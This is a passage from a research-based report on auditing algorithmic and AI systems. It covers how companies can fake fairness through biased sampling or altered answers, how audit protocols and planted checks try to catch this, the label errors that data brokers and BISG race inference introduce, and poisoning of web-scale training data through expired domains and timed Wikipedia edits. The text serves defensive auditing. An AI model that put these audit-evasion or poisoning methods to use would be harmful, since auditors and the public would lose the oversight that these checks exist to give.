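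A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is indexed at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59. Undoing a 24% fall raises 59 to about 78, which would shrink the algorithm's apparent benefit from 41% to 22%. This correction is probably too large, because it assumes that the emergency measures caused the whole fall, affected only the algorithmic feed and lasted throughout the experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the measures from a leaked congressional memo, and Meta had withdrawn several of those by early December. The full list is not public, so nobody outside Meta can do the calculation properly.

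The study's researchers stand by their results and say they had warned against simple readings of them. Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that it had not paid them. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the original paper.

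There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election was an obvious other reason to make them. However, Meta had no duty to register changes to the system the researchers were studying, even though they had registered their design in advance. Independent researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion if the company changes the system and does not give them the dates.

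### Choosing which decisions to show

An audited party can also mislead by selecting which genuine records to share. Audits for discrimination often measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A lender that approved 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women would have a gap of 0.2. If, as evidence of fairness, it published only 100 approvals and 100 rejections for each sex from these decisions, the gap in that sample would be zero.

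This version is fairly easy to catch. The lender has included too few approved men, and approved men tend to earn more, so the men in the sample have lower incomes than the lender's male applicants as a whole. An auditor who knows roughly what the applicants are like may notice the difference.

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a company can select a sample of its decisions that looks fair and is hard to recognize as biased. Their method sets how many approvals and rejections the sample needs from each group, then chooses people so that the sample otherwise resembles the full dataset as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of data points into another. For a few thousand people, the computation takes a few seconds.

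Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on how well an auditor could tell such a sample from an honest one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare distributions. The limit holds even if the auditor knows the true distribution. In experiments on invented loan data and two real datasets, the chosen samples had small gaps and aroused little suspicion. The proof covers only that test, so a different one might work better.

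The more reliable defence is to let the auditor draw the sample. The company can first seal the full dataset with a Merkle root, and the auditor can then pick entries at random. The seal does not show that the dataset is complete, so the auditor would also need a list of applicants from another source.

### Two changed answers in 400

When an auditor sends questions to a live system, the company can manipulate the audit by changing a few of the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum number it would have to change.

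Suppose an auditor asks a hiring system about 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups. Changing one answer from "reject" to "accept" raises one group's acceptance rate by 1/200, or 0.005. If the gap is 0.06 and the rules allow 0.05, the company has to hide 0.01, and two changed answers are enough. In general, the smallest number of changes is at least

(*g* − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

rounded up, where *g* is the true gap, ε is the permitted gap and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group. If one group had only 40 people in the audit, a single change would shift its rate by 0.025, so one would do.

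A planted check is a question whose correct answer the auditor already knows. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor has planted *k* checks that the company fails to recognise with probability *q*, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

With two changes among 400 answers, five checks and *q* = 0.8, the formula gives about 2%. Fifty checks would raise this to only 18%. The formula treats the checks as independent draws, which is reasonable when they are a small part of the audit.

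The reliability of this check depends on where the auditor gets the correct answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest querying the system through its public interface or paying people to label the examples. Human labels show what the system should have answered, but a system can make mistakes without any manipulation by the company. The credit models in their experiments were right about 82% of the time, so an auditor who treated every disagreement with a human label as fraud would often accuse honest companies. Answers the auditor collected earlier as an ordinary customer are much better checks, provided the system gives the same answer to the same question and the company has not updated it since.

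### Hiding the audit among other questions

The company can get away with two changes because it knows which 400 questions count. Godinot and colleagues propose hiding them in a larger set:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set, perhaps 2,000 applicants.
2. The company runs its system on all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a short digest, which commits it to that table.
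3. The auditor secretly picks 400 applicants at random, including some planted checks, and retrieves only their answers.
4. The auditor computes the gap and compares the planted checks with the known answers.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one item in a database without revealing which one. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a 1 only in the third place, and encrypts each number separately. Two encrypted zeros look as different from each other as an encrypted zero and an encrypted one, so the company can't tell which place holds the 1. The company can still calculate with the encrypted numbers, so it multiplies each answer by the matching one and adds up the results. This multiplies every answer except the third by zero, so the total is an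 encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt.

Real systems arrange the answers in a grid to save work. Godinot and colleagues use a version called VeriSimplePIR, which also lets the auditor verify that the replies come from the table the company committed to. A query took about 28 milliseconds on a 128-megabyte table and 3.6 seconds on an 8-gigabyte table, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

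### How much the hidden set adds

Godinot and colleagues prove that the company passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it makes this many well-chosen changes to the table:

(*g* − ε + γ) × *N*ₘᵢₙ, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)

*N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The company needs the extra term γ as a safety margin because it cannot know whether the auditor's random 400 will show a larger gap than the full 2,000. If the two groups are equal in size and the company wants a 95% chance of passing, γ is about 0.21. Hiding 0.01 then takes 220 changes instead of two, and five planted checks would catch the company 37% of the time.

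They describe this as the effort that the protocol forces on a dishonest company, but the theorem shows only that 220 changes are enough, not that the company needs that many. Suppose the rules allow a gap of 0.25 and the true gap is 0.26. A normal approximation for the random sample gives the company's chances of passing with fewer changes.

| Audit | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that five checks catch it |
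|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows the 400 questions | 2 of 400 | 100% | 2% |
| Hidden among 2,000 | 0 | About 41% | 0% |
| Hidden among 2,000 | 10 | About 50% | 2% |
| Hidden among 2,000 | About 80 | About 95% | 15% |
| Hidden among 2,000 | 220 | Over 99% | 37% |

When the audit includes a hidden set, a company that changes ten answers runs the same risk of detection as one that changes two in the ordinary audit, because it has changed the same proportion. But it passes only about half the time, while the company that changes two in the ordinary audit is certain to pass. A cautious company can raise its chance of passing to 95% with about 80 changes, well below the theorem's 220. The hidden set makes cheating harder, but by much less than the theorem's figure suggests.

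The example permits a gap of 0.25, far larger than most regulators would accept, because the theorem cannot otherwise be applied. The theorem requires the company to reduce the gap in the table to ε − γ. If the rules allow 0.05, that target is about −0.16, which is impossible because a gap cannot be negative. An audit of 400 people is also too small for a limit of 0.05. If about half the applicants get a favourable answer, a system with no gap in the candidate set would fail about a quarter of the time by chance.

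The reported results come from three datasets: credit card defaults, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and hate speech (HateDay). The researchers trained a model on each, measured its gaps and calculated what a company would have to do to hide half of a gap. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set.

| Dataset and attribute | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden set | Caught by 50 checks, ordinary audit | Caught by 50 checks, hidden set |
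|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hidden set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most of the seven combinations of dataset and attribute that the researchers tested. But in all seven, the permitted gap was smaller than γ, so the theorem's target could not be reached. The researchers instead counted the changes needed to remove the gap entirely. This accounts for the doubling, because the company hides the whole gap in the audit with the hidden set but only half of it in the ordinary audit, and so changes twice the proportion of answers. If it hid only half in both audits, each planted check would be equally likely to catch it.

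The HateDay result is poor under either design. The gap was only 0.008 and the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidate set, so a company could hide the problem with very few changes. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately to avoid this imbalance.

### A cleaner model for the audit

The company knows the whole candidate set, so it can fill in the whole table with answers from a fairer model than the one its customers use. The digest commits the company to those answers but doesn't show which model produced them. Godinot and colleagues accept that a company can still manipulate the whole set, and describe the protocol as a proof of concept.

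Planted checks from the public interface can help here, because the two models will disagree on some applicants. If they disagree on 5% of them, 50 checks with *q* = 0.8 have an 87% chance of including a disagreement that exposes the company, compared with 18% for five checks. Technical proofs of which model produced an answer would be more direct.

A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change the model later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model can be if it has to give the same answers as the old one to every question the auditor asked. For example, a fair model might accept half of each of two groups of 1,000 people. To create the largest gap in acceptance rates, the company would accept the 500 rejected people in one group and reject the 500 accepted people in the other. If the auditor has checked 400 of these 1,000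 decisions, the company can't change them, but it can still change the other 600, which raises the gap from 0 to 0.6.

This is a worst case, since a company that ran such a model would be making absurd decisions about hundreds of people. When Verma and colleagues tested ordinary types of model, which cannot fit every possible pattern of answers, the gap stayed below the theoretical figure. It shrank as the auditor asked more questions but did not disappear. If a company replaces its model after an audit, the certificate provides little evidence about the new one, so the auditor should come back, preferably without warning.

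Some manipulation is harder to call cheating. Developers routinely train several models that perform about equally well, and a company can pick the one that looks best on the measure the auditor uses. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that this selection can stay hidden under most levels of audit access. An auditor who retrained the chosen model from the company's code and data would reproduce it exactly and find nothing wrong. To discover the selection, the auditor needs a record of the rejected models, which the company has little reason to volunteer.

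### What the auditor already knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study auditors who bring their own labelled examples and count how often the company's answers disagree with the labels. A company that has changed its answers to look fair will usually disagree more often than an honest one. If the number of disagreements exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company is cheating.

The company must not know the labeled examples the auditor uses, because it could then search for a set of answers that is both fair and close enough to the labels. Under the paper's assumptions, such a set always exists. A public dataset therefore gives the auditor no protection against a careful company.

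Secrecy does not always prevent deception, because the threshold has to leave room for honest mistakes and a company can hide its changes within that allowance. In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Asking up to 5,000 questions reduced the concealable difference to almost nothing when the task was recognising smiles, which models do accurately. On harder tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job, some unfairness remained hidden however many questions the auditor asked. The method also fails completely if the auditor's own labels show no gap between groups, because a faked fair result then matches what the auditor expects.

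Private labels and hidden audit sets both depend on an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with one of several auditors, who then reports false answers. Its proposed defence compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's own earlier ones, so that an honest auditor does not look suspicious just for differing from the others.

### Test accounts

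An auditor can avoid the official channel by posing as a customer, using an account that researchers call a sock puppet. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists five ways to audit a platform: using sock puppets, reading its code, scraping its pages, having software act through real users' accounts, and collecting data from volunteers.

*WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of TikTok in which researchers created an account for a fictional 14-year-old girl and searched for videos about teenage pregnancy. If the company does not recognise such an account, it has no reason to treat it differently, and auditors can also check what the company tells them against the account's results.

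The company may well recognise a test account, because a new account has no friends, purchases or viewing history, and a hundred of them from the same office would look odd. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) notes that researchers' accounts may lack the authenticity, diversity and history of real ones. This is a problem even when the company is honest, because a system that adapts to each user may treat long-standing users differently from test accounts.

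An auditor who compares data from a company's official interface with data from its public pages has to know how much the two normally differ before treating a mismatch as evidence of manipulation. Jeon and colleagues sent matching requests to TikTok's official research interface and to two tools that scrape its public pages, over 30 days in August 2025. The results for hashtags and keywords differed substantially in the dates and popularity of the videos. Only requests for a particular user's videos gave complete and consistent results. The interface and the web pages retrieve videos in different ways, so their results can differ without any bad faith by the company.

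### Data donated by users

EU law lets people download the data that a platform holds about them, and some give their copy to researchers. These copies contain real users' histories, which test accounts lack. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues used donated viewing histories to test the official interface that TikTok had opened to European researchers in 2023.

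Researchers requested details from TikTok's interface for about 260,000 videos that donors had encountered. It returned nothing for 70,239 of them, without an explanation. The researchers then scraped TikTok's public pages and found that about 36% of the missing videos were deleted or private. Most of the rest were publicly viewable.

Some gaps came from how the interface handled requests. If a batch of 100 videos included one that was no longer public, the interface sometimes left out others that were still public. The researchers recovered about 12,000 videos by regrouping them and then requesting them one at a time. Even after this, roughly one in eight of the original videos was public but unavailable through the interface.

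Many of the 70,239 missing videos were ads, and others came from creators in Canada, whom the interface excludes according to TikTok's documentation. The interface also withheld TikTok's own videos, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed US ban. The researchers found 163 accounts for which it returned nothing, and 73 of these were not listed as Canadian. About a fifth of the missing videos remained unexplained. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had not publicly explained the inconsistencies when the report came out.

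The pattern looks more like a mixture of undocumented rules and faults than an attempt to fool anyone, and the researchers make no accusation. Even so, an auditor who used the interface to study advertising would miss many ads and couldn't tell this from the results.

The researchers could detect this because the donated data gave them a list of videos to look for. An auditor who asks the interface for all videos with a certain hashtag has no such list. The researchers also needed scraping to distinguish deleted videos from withheld ones. Platforms' terms of service often forbid scraping, and the report argues that regulators should protect researchers who do it.

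People who donate their data are volunteers and may not resemble other users, and the company produces the files they donate. A company that wanted to hide something could leave it out of both these files and the research interface. It would have to do this for every user who requests their data, because it does not know who will donate it, and a single user's screenshot or screen recording could expose the omission.

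## Data brokers and inferred personal attributes in bias audits

To compare how a system treats two groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to each, and the audited company often has no record of this. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Most US states do not record race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), and Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw their ads. Auditors therefore buy the missing attributes, infer them, or start from a list of people whose attributes they already know.

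### From the first record to the auditor

According to *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026), data brokers combine public records with location data from phones and tracking data from websites and apps. The data may pass through several companies. General Motors, for example, sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, which used it to create risk scores for car insurers. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) describes a service in which brokers add attributes to a company's existing customer records.

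Brokers also guess personal attributes. In slides titled *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker give the example of inferring someone's age from visits to retirement home websites. A buyer may not be able to tell an age guessed this way from one based on a recorded date of birth.

| Step | How honest data goes wrong | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | People mistype forms; public records go out of date | Someone submits forms for invented people |
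| Linking records to a person | The broker attaches a record to a relative or a stranger | The broker accepts doubtful links to report more matches |
| Inference | Browsing history or a surname suggests the wrong age, sex or race | The broker sells guesses as recorded facts |
| Resale | A copy keeps errors that the first seller has corrected | A reseller fills empty fields with invented values |
| Delivery to the auditor | An old address leads to the wrong person | The audited company edits the labels first |

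### Two brokers with the same mistake

An auditor who buys data from two brokers and compares them can still miss errors, as Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Errors in Big Data*, a study of property records from two large US brokers, ATTOM and Cotality. They compared the brokers' data with Cook County's records of house sales from 2018 to 2021. For each broker, about 1.5% of the matched sale prices were wrong by more than 5%.

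The two brokers made identical errors on the same sales more often than not. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about the same sale fewer than 30 times in about 130,000. An auditor who saw two matching prices would probably have taken the match as confirmation that the price was correct.

The brokers probably fill in missing prices the same way. One of them told the researchers that when a county does not supply a price, the broker may calculate one from the tax paid on the sale. Cook County has 75 municipalities that set their own rates for this tax. If the calculation uses a rate one and a half times the real one, a $300,000 house appears to have sold for $200,000. About half of ATTOM's wrong prices were two-thirds of the true price, which fits this explanation. To check whether the county's records were wrong instead, Smith and colleagues compared 37 disagreements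 for each broker with the original deeds. The deeds matched the county's records in 33 cases for Cotality and 36 for ATTOM.

The same can happen with age or race if two brokers buy from one supplier or infer these attributes the same way. Brokers often sell data to each other, so auditors should count original sources rather than sellers. Two auditors who buy from the same supplier also share its errors. Comparing totals doesn't help much, because the overall spread of prices in both brokers' data looked much like the county's.

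### How accurate purchased attributes are

The best-known test of broker accuracy, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), is now old. It examined more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. An audience is a ready-made group of people, such as women or sports fans, that advertisers can pay to reach. According to a summary in Nonagon's *How bad can digital targeting get*, brokers got people's gender right 42% of the time on average (range 26% to 63%) and did better on interests such as sport and travel, at 62% to 88%. Another summary, in *Frontier Papers*, reports that in one of the tests brokers identified the intended people 24.4% of the time, compared with 26.5% for random selection.

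A later study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), covered 15 brokers in five field tests. Better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. This is a serious problem for lending audits because income also affects who gets a loan.

More recent evidence is less complete. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers requested their own files from brokers. Some files gave several age ranges for one person or listed contradictory interests, and two brokers had wrongly inferred that a researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish.

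Even a correct attribute is useless if the broker attaches it to the wrong person. Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) measured this in *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, using data from 2019–20. Two companies, LiveRamp and Kochava, had linked people in US voter records to advertising identifiers on phones. A survey company that both researchers had been associated with had asked some of the phones' users for their age and gender. The researchers checked whether these answers matched the linked voter's gender and age bracket (one of five).

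Both matched in only 21.8% of 119 LiveRamp links, and in 23.6% of the Kochava links that the company had labelled as identifying an individual. Strangers would match about 10% of the time by chance. If correct links always match, the share of correct links is

(0.236 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 15%

for Kochava, and about 13% for LiveRamp. LiveRamp's match rate, the share of voter records for which it returned any identifier, was 65%, which gives a very different impression. The samples were not representative and the products have probably changed since, but an auditor who used links this poor to find the race of an app's users would mostly be looking at other people's records.

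### Guessing race from a name and address

Auditors who cannot buy race data often infer it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live. For surname *s*, place *g* and racial group *r*, the probability is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) P(*g* | *r*′)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. A neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 10,000 of its White residents. The probability that someone there with that surname is Black is then 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3), or 25%.

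The BISG formula is correct only if surname and place are unrelated within each racial group, but relatives who share a surname often live near each other. BISG also tends to assign people the race of most of their neighbours, so it makes more mistakes about people who are a racial minority where they live.

North Carolina is useful for testing BISG because it asks voters to report their race. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied BISG to 100,000 of the state's voters and labelled those whose probability of belonging to one group passed 50%. Of those labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled White, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced the share of White voters among those labelled Black to 38%, but a stricter threshold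 leaves more people without a label.

### What random errors do to a gap

Suppose a lender approves a share *p*₁ of group 1 and *p*₂ of group 2. Let *a* be the share of people labelled group 1 who really belong to it, and *b* the same for group 2. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the lender's decisions, the auditor will find these approval rates:

- labelled group 1: *a* *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) *p*₂
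- labelled group 2: *b* *p*₂ + (1 − *b*) *p*₁

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

This is the two-group case of a more general result that Xin and colleagues derive. With true approval rates of 60% and 50%, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, the auditor finds rates of 58% and 51%, a gap of 7 points instead of the true 10. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the auditor finds no gap, however large the true one is.

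A broker may advertise a different accuracy figure from the one an auditor needs for the formula. "We correctly identify 90% of Black customers" gives the share of Black customers who get the right label. An auditor cannot work out from this figure alone what share of the people labelled Black are Black, because that also depends on how many White customers the broker mislabels as Black.

For the Black and White voters in North Carolina, *a* is about 0.51 and *b* is about 0.85. A true 10-point gap between the two groups would appear as 3.6 points, and the auditor would need about seven and a half times as many people to distinguish it from chance.

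### Errors related to the outcome

The formula fails if mislabelled people were approved at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 people in each group are mislabelled. All 100 members of A who were labelled B were approved, and all 100 members of B who were labelled A were rejected.

| Approvals in A and B | True gap | Gap with random errors | Gap with these errors |
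|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | None | None | B ahead by 20 points |
| 600 and 400 | A ahead by 20 points | A ahead by 16 points | None |
| 550 and 450 | A ahead by 10 points | A ahead by 8 points | B ahead by 10 points |

The labels are 90% correct in every row, but they create a false gap in the first, hide a real one in the second and reverse the direction of the gap in the third.

Honest errors are rarely this extreme, but they can be related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Using a version of BISG that also considers first names, the researchers calculated that mislabelling alone would shrink this gap to $1.71, close to the simple formula's result of about $1.76. But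 when they compared the linked premiums by inferred race, the gap grew to $3.42. Premiums and labelling errors both vary by neighbourhood, so a White person in a mostly Black area was more likely to be labelled Black and also tended to have a higher premium.

BISG can also underestimate disparities in practice. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites research on small business loans in which the approval gap was 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with race inferred from images. An auditor therefore cannot assume the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

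Anyone trying to produce the errors in the table on purpose would need to control the labels and know the loan decisions. A lender that adds the labels to its own file before giving it to the auditor meets both conditions. A broker usually does not know who got a loan, so an auditor should send it the names without the decisions and get the labels directly from the broker.

None of the studies discussed here documents anyone deliberately corrupting broker data to influence an AI audit, and there may be no such case on the public record. That is only mildly reassuring, because few auditors have had correct labels to compare with the purchased ones.

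### An audit that started from voter records

In an earlier study, *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann took people's race from North Carolina's voter records instead of inferring it from names. They tested whether Black people made up a larger share of the audience Meta chose for ads for for-profit colleges than for ads for similar public colleges. They uploaded a list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 White people from the voter records to Meta, which matched it to user accounts.

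Meta reports the region where people saw an ad but not their race. The researchers therefore took all the Black voters from one set of regions and all the White voters from another, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. They targeted the two colleges' ads at the same list of voters at the same time, for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 each.

The researchers dealt with labelling errors mainly through the design of the experiment. They ignored views outside the chosen regions, since they could not tell the race of someone who was travelling. They also repeated every test with the regions swapped, in case geography had caused the result. Anything that affected both ads equally, such as fewer White people being online that day, could not explain a difference between them.

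In all six tests with neutral images, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black people, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The difference was 7 percentage points in one of these tests and 11 points when the same pair of colleges was tested with images from their real ads.

The matching is the weak point, because Meta does it. A later study, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), found that lists with equal numbers of Black and White voters became about 43% Black and 57% White after matching. This imbalance would not explain a difference between two ads shown to the same list, and occasional wrong matches would probably make a real difference look smaller. Still, the auditors cannot inspect the matches, and the counts by region also come from Meta.

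Few states have voter records that include race, so the 2024 study of inferred attributes examined what happens if auditors use BISG to infer race when building their lists. Its proofs show that labelling errors can shrink the measured racial difference in delivery between two ads but cannot create one, provided that the platform's choices depend on people's true race and are unrelated to the errors. In simulations with 10,000 people, an uncorrected test missed cases in which the algorithm cut Black users' chance of seeing an ad by about 8 to 26%. A test corrected using known error rates detected them. The researchers have not tried the correction on real ads, where the error rates would be less certain.

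An official audit of Meta depends even more on the company's labels. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to reduce differences in who sees housing ads. A reviewer that Meta pays, with the department's consent, checks whether it has done so. Meta infers race with BISG, adds random noise to protect privacy and sends the reviewer total views by group. Imana, Shen and colleagues point out that the reviewer recalculates the results from these totals without access to Meta's internal data. The reviewer can therefore find arithmetic errors but is unlikely to find wrong race labels.

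### Checking the labels

An auditor can find out the true attributes of a random sample of people, for instance by asking them, and use the sample to estimate *a* and *b*. If the errors are random, dividing the measured gap by (*a* + *b* − 1) corrects it. The auditor has to check approved and rejected people separately to find out whether the errors are random. In the first row of the table above, everyone labelled A who was approved belongs to A, but 100 of the 600 people labelled A who were rejected belong to B. A sample of 100 from each of these two groups would contain about 17 errors among the rejected and none among the approved, a difference that can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 90%.

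Statistical corrections can help if such a sample is unavailable, but they need their own assumptions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes one called BIRDiE and tests it on North Carolina voters. BIRDiE assumes that surnames have no effect on the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. This would be a poor assumption for a hiring system that reads applicants' names.

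Auditors can check purchased data with seeded records, which are records with known values that they place in a data source to see what comes back. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers created test profiles and bought one back from QuoteWizard, which sells the details of potential customers. All but two fields were accurate. The researchers suspect that data sellers fill gaps with placeholder values or data from other brokers.

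If a broker gets 10% of records wrong, 30 seeds have a 96% chance of exposing at least one error, but they are too few to show whether the errors are related to the outcome. Real volunteers make better seeds than invented people, who may be easy to recognise or have no history for the broker to find.

When the auditor knows only how many labels might be wrong, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose 1,000 people have each label, half of each group got loans, and up to 100 labels in each group may be wrong. The measured gap in approval rates is zero, but the true gap could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. Xin and colleagues recommend research on such bounds. The bounds may be too wide to show whether a company discriminated, but a sample with verified labels can narrow them.

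Auditors can make some of these checks easier with a contract that requires the broker to name the original source of each field, give the date of collection and mark inferred values. Smith and colleagues found that brokers generally do not publish this information. Konitzer and Rothschild recommend that buyers also ask for evidence that matches are correct, including how the vendor tested them and on which people, and whether a match identifies a person or only a household. A broker can still lie, but the named sources can help the auditor spot two brokers with the same supplier.

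Self-reported attributes avoid most of these problems where the law allows companies to collect them. Many people are reluctant to tell an insurer or lender their race, so Xin and colleagues point to a British government proposal for trusted intermediaries. These would hold the data and run the comparison without telling the company anyone's race.

People whose attributes are unknown may differ from everyone else. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency whose Google ads reached many users with no gender label. They note that such users are more likely to be non-binary or to have a small online footprint, which is associated with lower income. An audit that excludes these users could miss unfair treatment of poorer people even if every remaining label is correct.

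## Training data scraped from the web

Before an auditor examines a training dataset, they need to know whether the developer trained the model on it. With data from the web, this can be hard to establish even when everyone is honest. For example, researchers studying Stable Diffusion, an image generator, needed images that had definitely been in its training data. Its developers had used LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion entries, but each entry contains only a web address and a caption, not the image. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that the researchers could not guarantee the model had seen all of their images, because the content at a web address can change or disappear. About 10% of the links were already dead.

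### The same list, different images

Publishers of large image datasets often share only a list of web addresses, because storing the images is expensive and copyright or privacy law may forbid passing them on. Each user downloads the images separately, so two people who use the same list a year apart get different datasets with the same name.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares a 2018 copy of the images in CC3M, a list of 3.3 million web images, with a new download from 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. An auditor who rebuilt the dataset that year would therefore have had exact copies of only a third of what a developer had downloaded in 2018.

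Most of these changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize or compress their images. Some downloads are not images. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding another dataset from its list of addresses, with safeguards against partial downloads and error pages saved as image files. An auditor who only counted files could mistake a folder of error pages for a complete dataset.

### Expired domains

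Someone can also change the images on purpose. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and decide what its old addresses return. A developer who then downloads the dataset gets the buyer's images with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view poisoning", because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same address. (This is not the same as the split view of a log.)

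At July 2023 prices, someone could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The researchers bought some of the expired domains to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They recorded the requests and returned only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified the image they had targeted. Changing a very small share of the data can therefore affect a model, but the test covered only one kind of image model and measured only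 errors on chosen images.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. Only one domain in CC3M fitted the pattern, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. More than 170 million images in LAION-400M had changed within months, so the researchers could check only a sample of the websites and could have missed a small attack.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

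Developers often train language models on the full copies of Wikipedia that the site publishes on a schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before then keeps the false text permanently.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone who timed their edits could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They calculated these figures from past edits and made no malicious edits themselves. A real attacker would probably achieve much less, because the figures ignore limits on editing speed and the blocking of suspicious accounts.

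An auditor who checks the live article will see the corrected version and miss the problem, so they need the dated snapshot that the developer used. Wikipedia also publishes the time of every edit, so an auditor can look for passages in the snapshot that editors removed soon afterwards. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or delay each snapshot by a day to include corrections from trusted moderators. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers do not report that it adopted either suggestion.

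### What dataset publishers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets in their original study added hashes of the images. The most popular download program also gained an option to check them, but three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners published guidance on securing AI data. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance warns of expired domains and timed edits, and recommends hashes.

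A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, drew the dataset from web data collected up to September 2022 but computed its image hashes in early 2023 (LAION, 2024). If someone replaced an image between those dates, the hash will match the replacement. An auditor should therefore check when the publisher computed the hashes as well as whether they match.

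The list can also change. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it released two cleaned versions, which leave out about 65 million and 176 million of the original entries. If a developer trained a model on the 2022 list, an auditor who inspects a cleaned version will underestimate how much objectionable material the training data contained.

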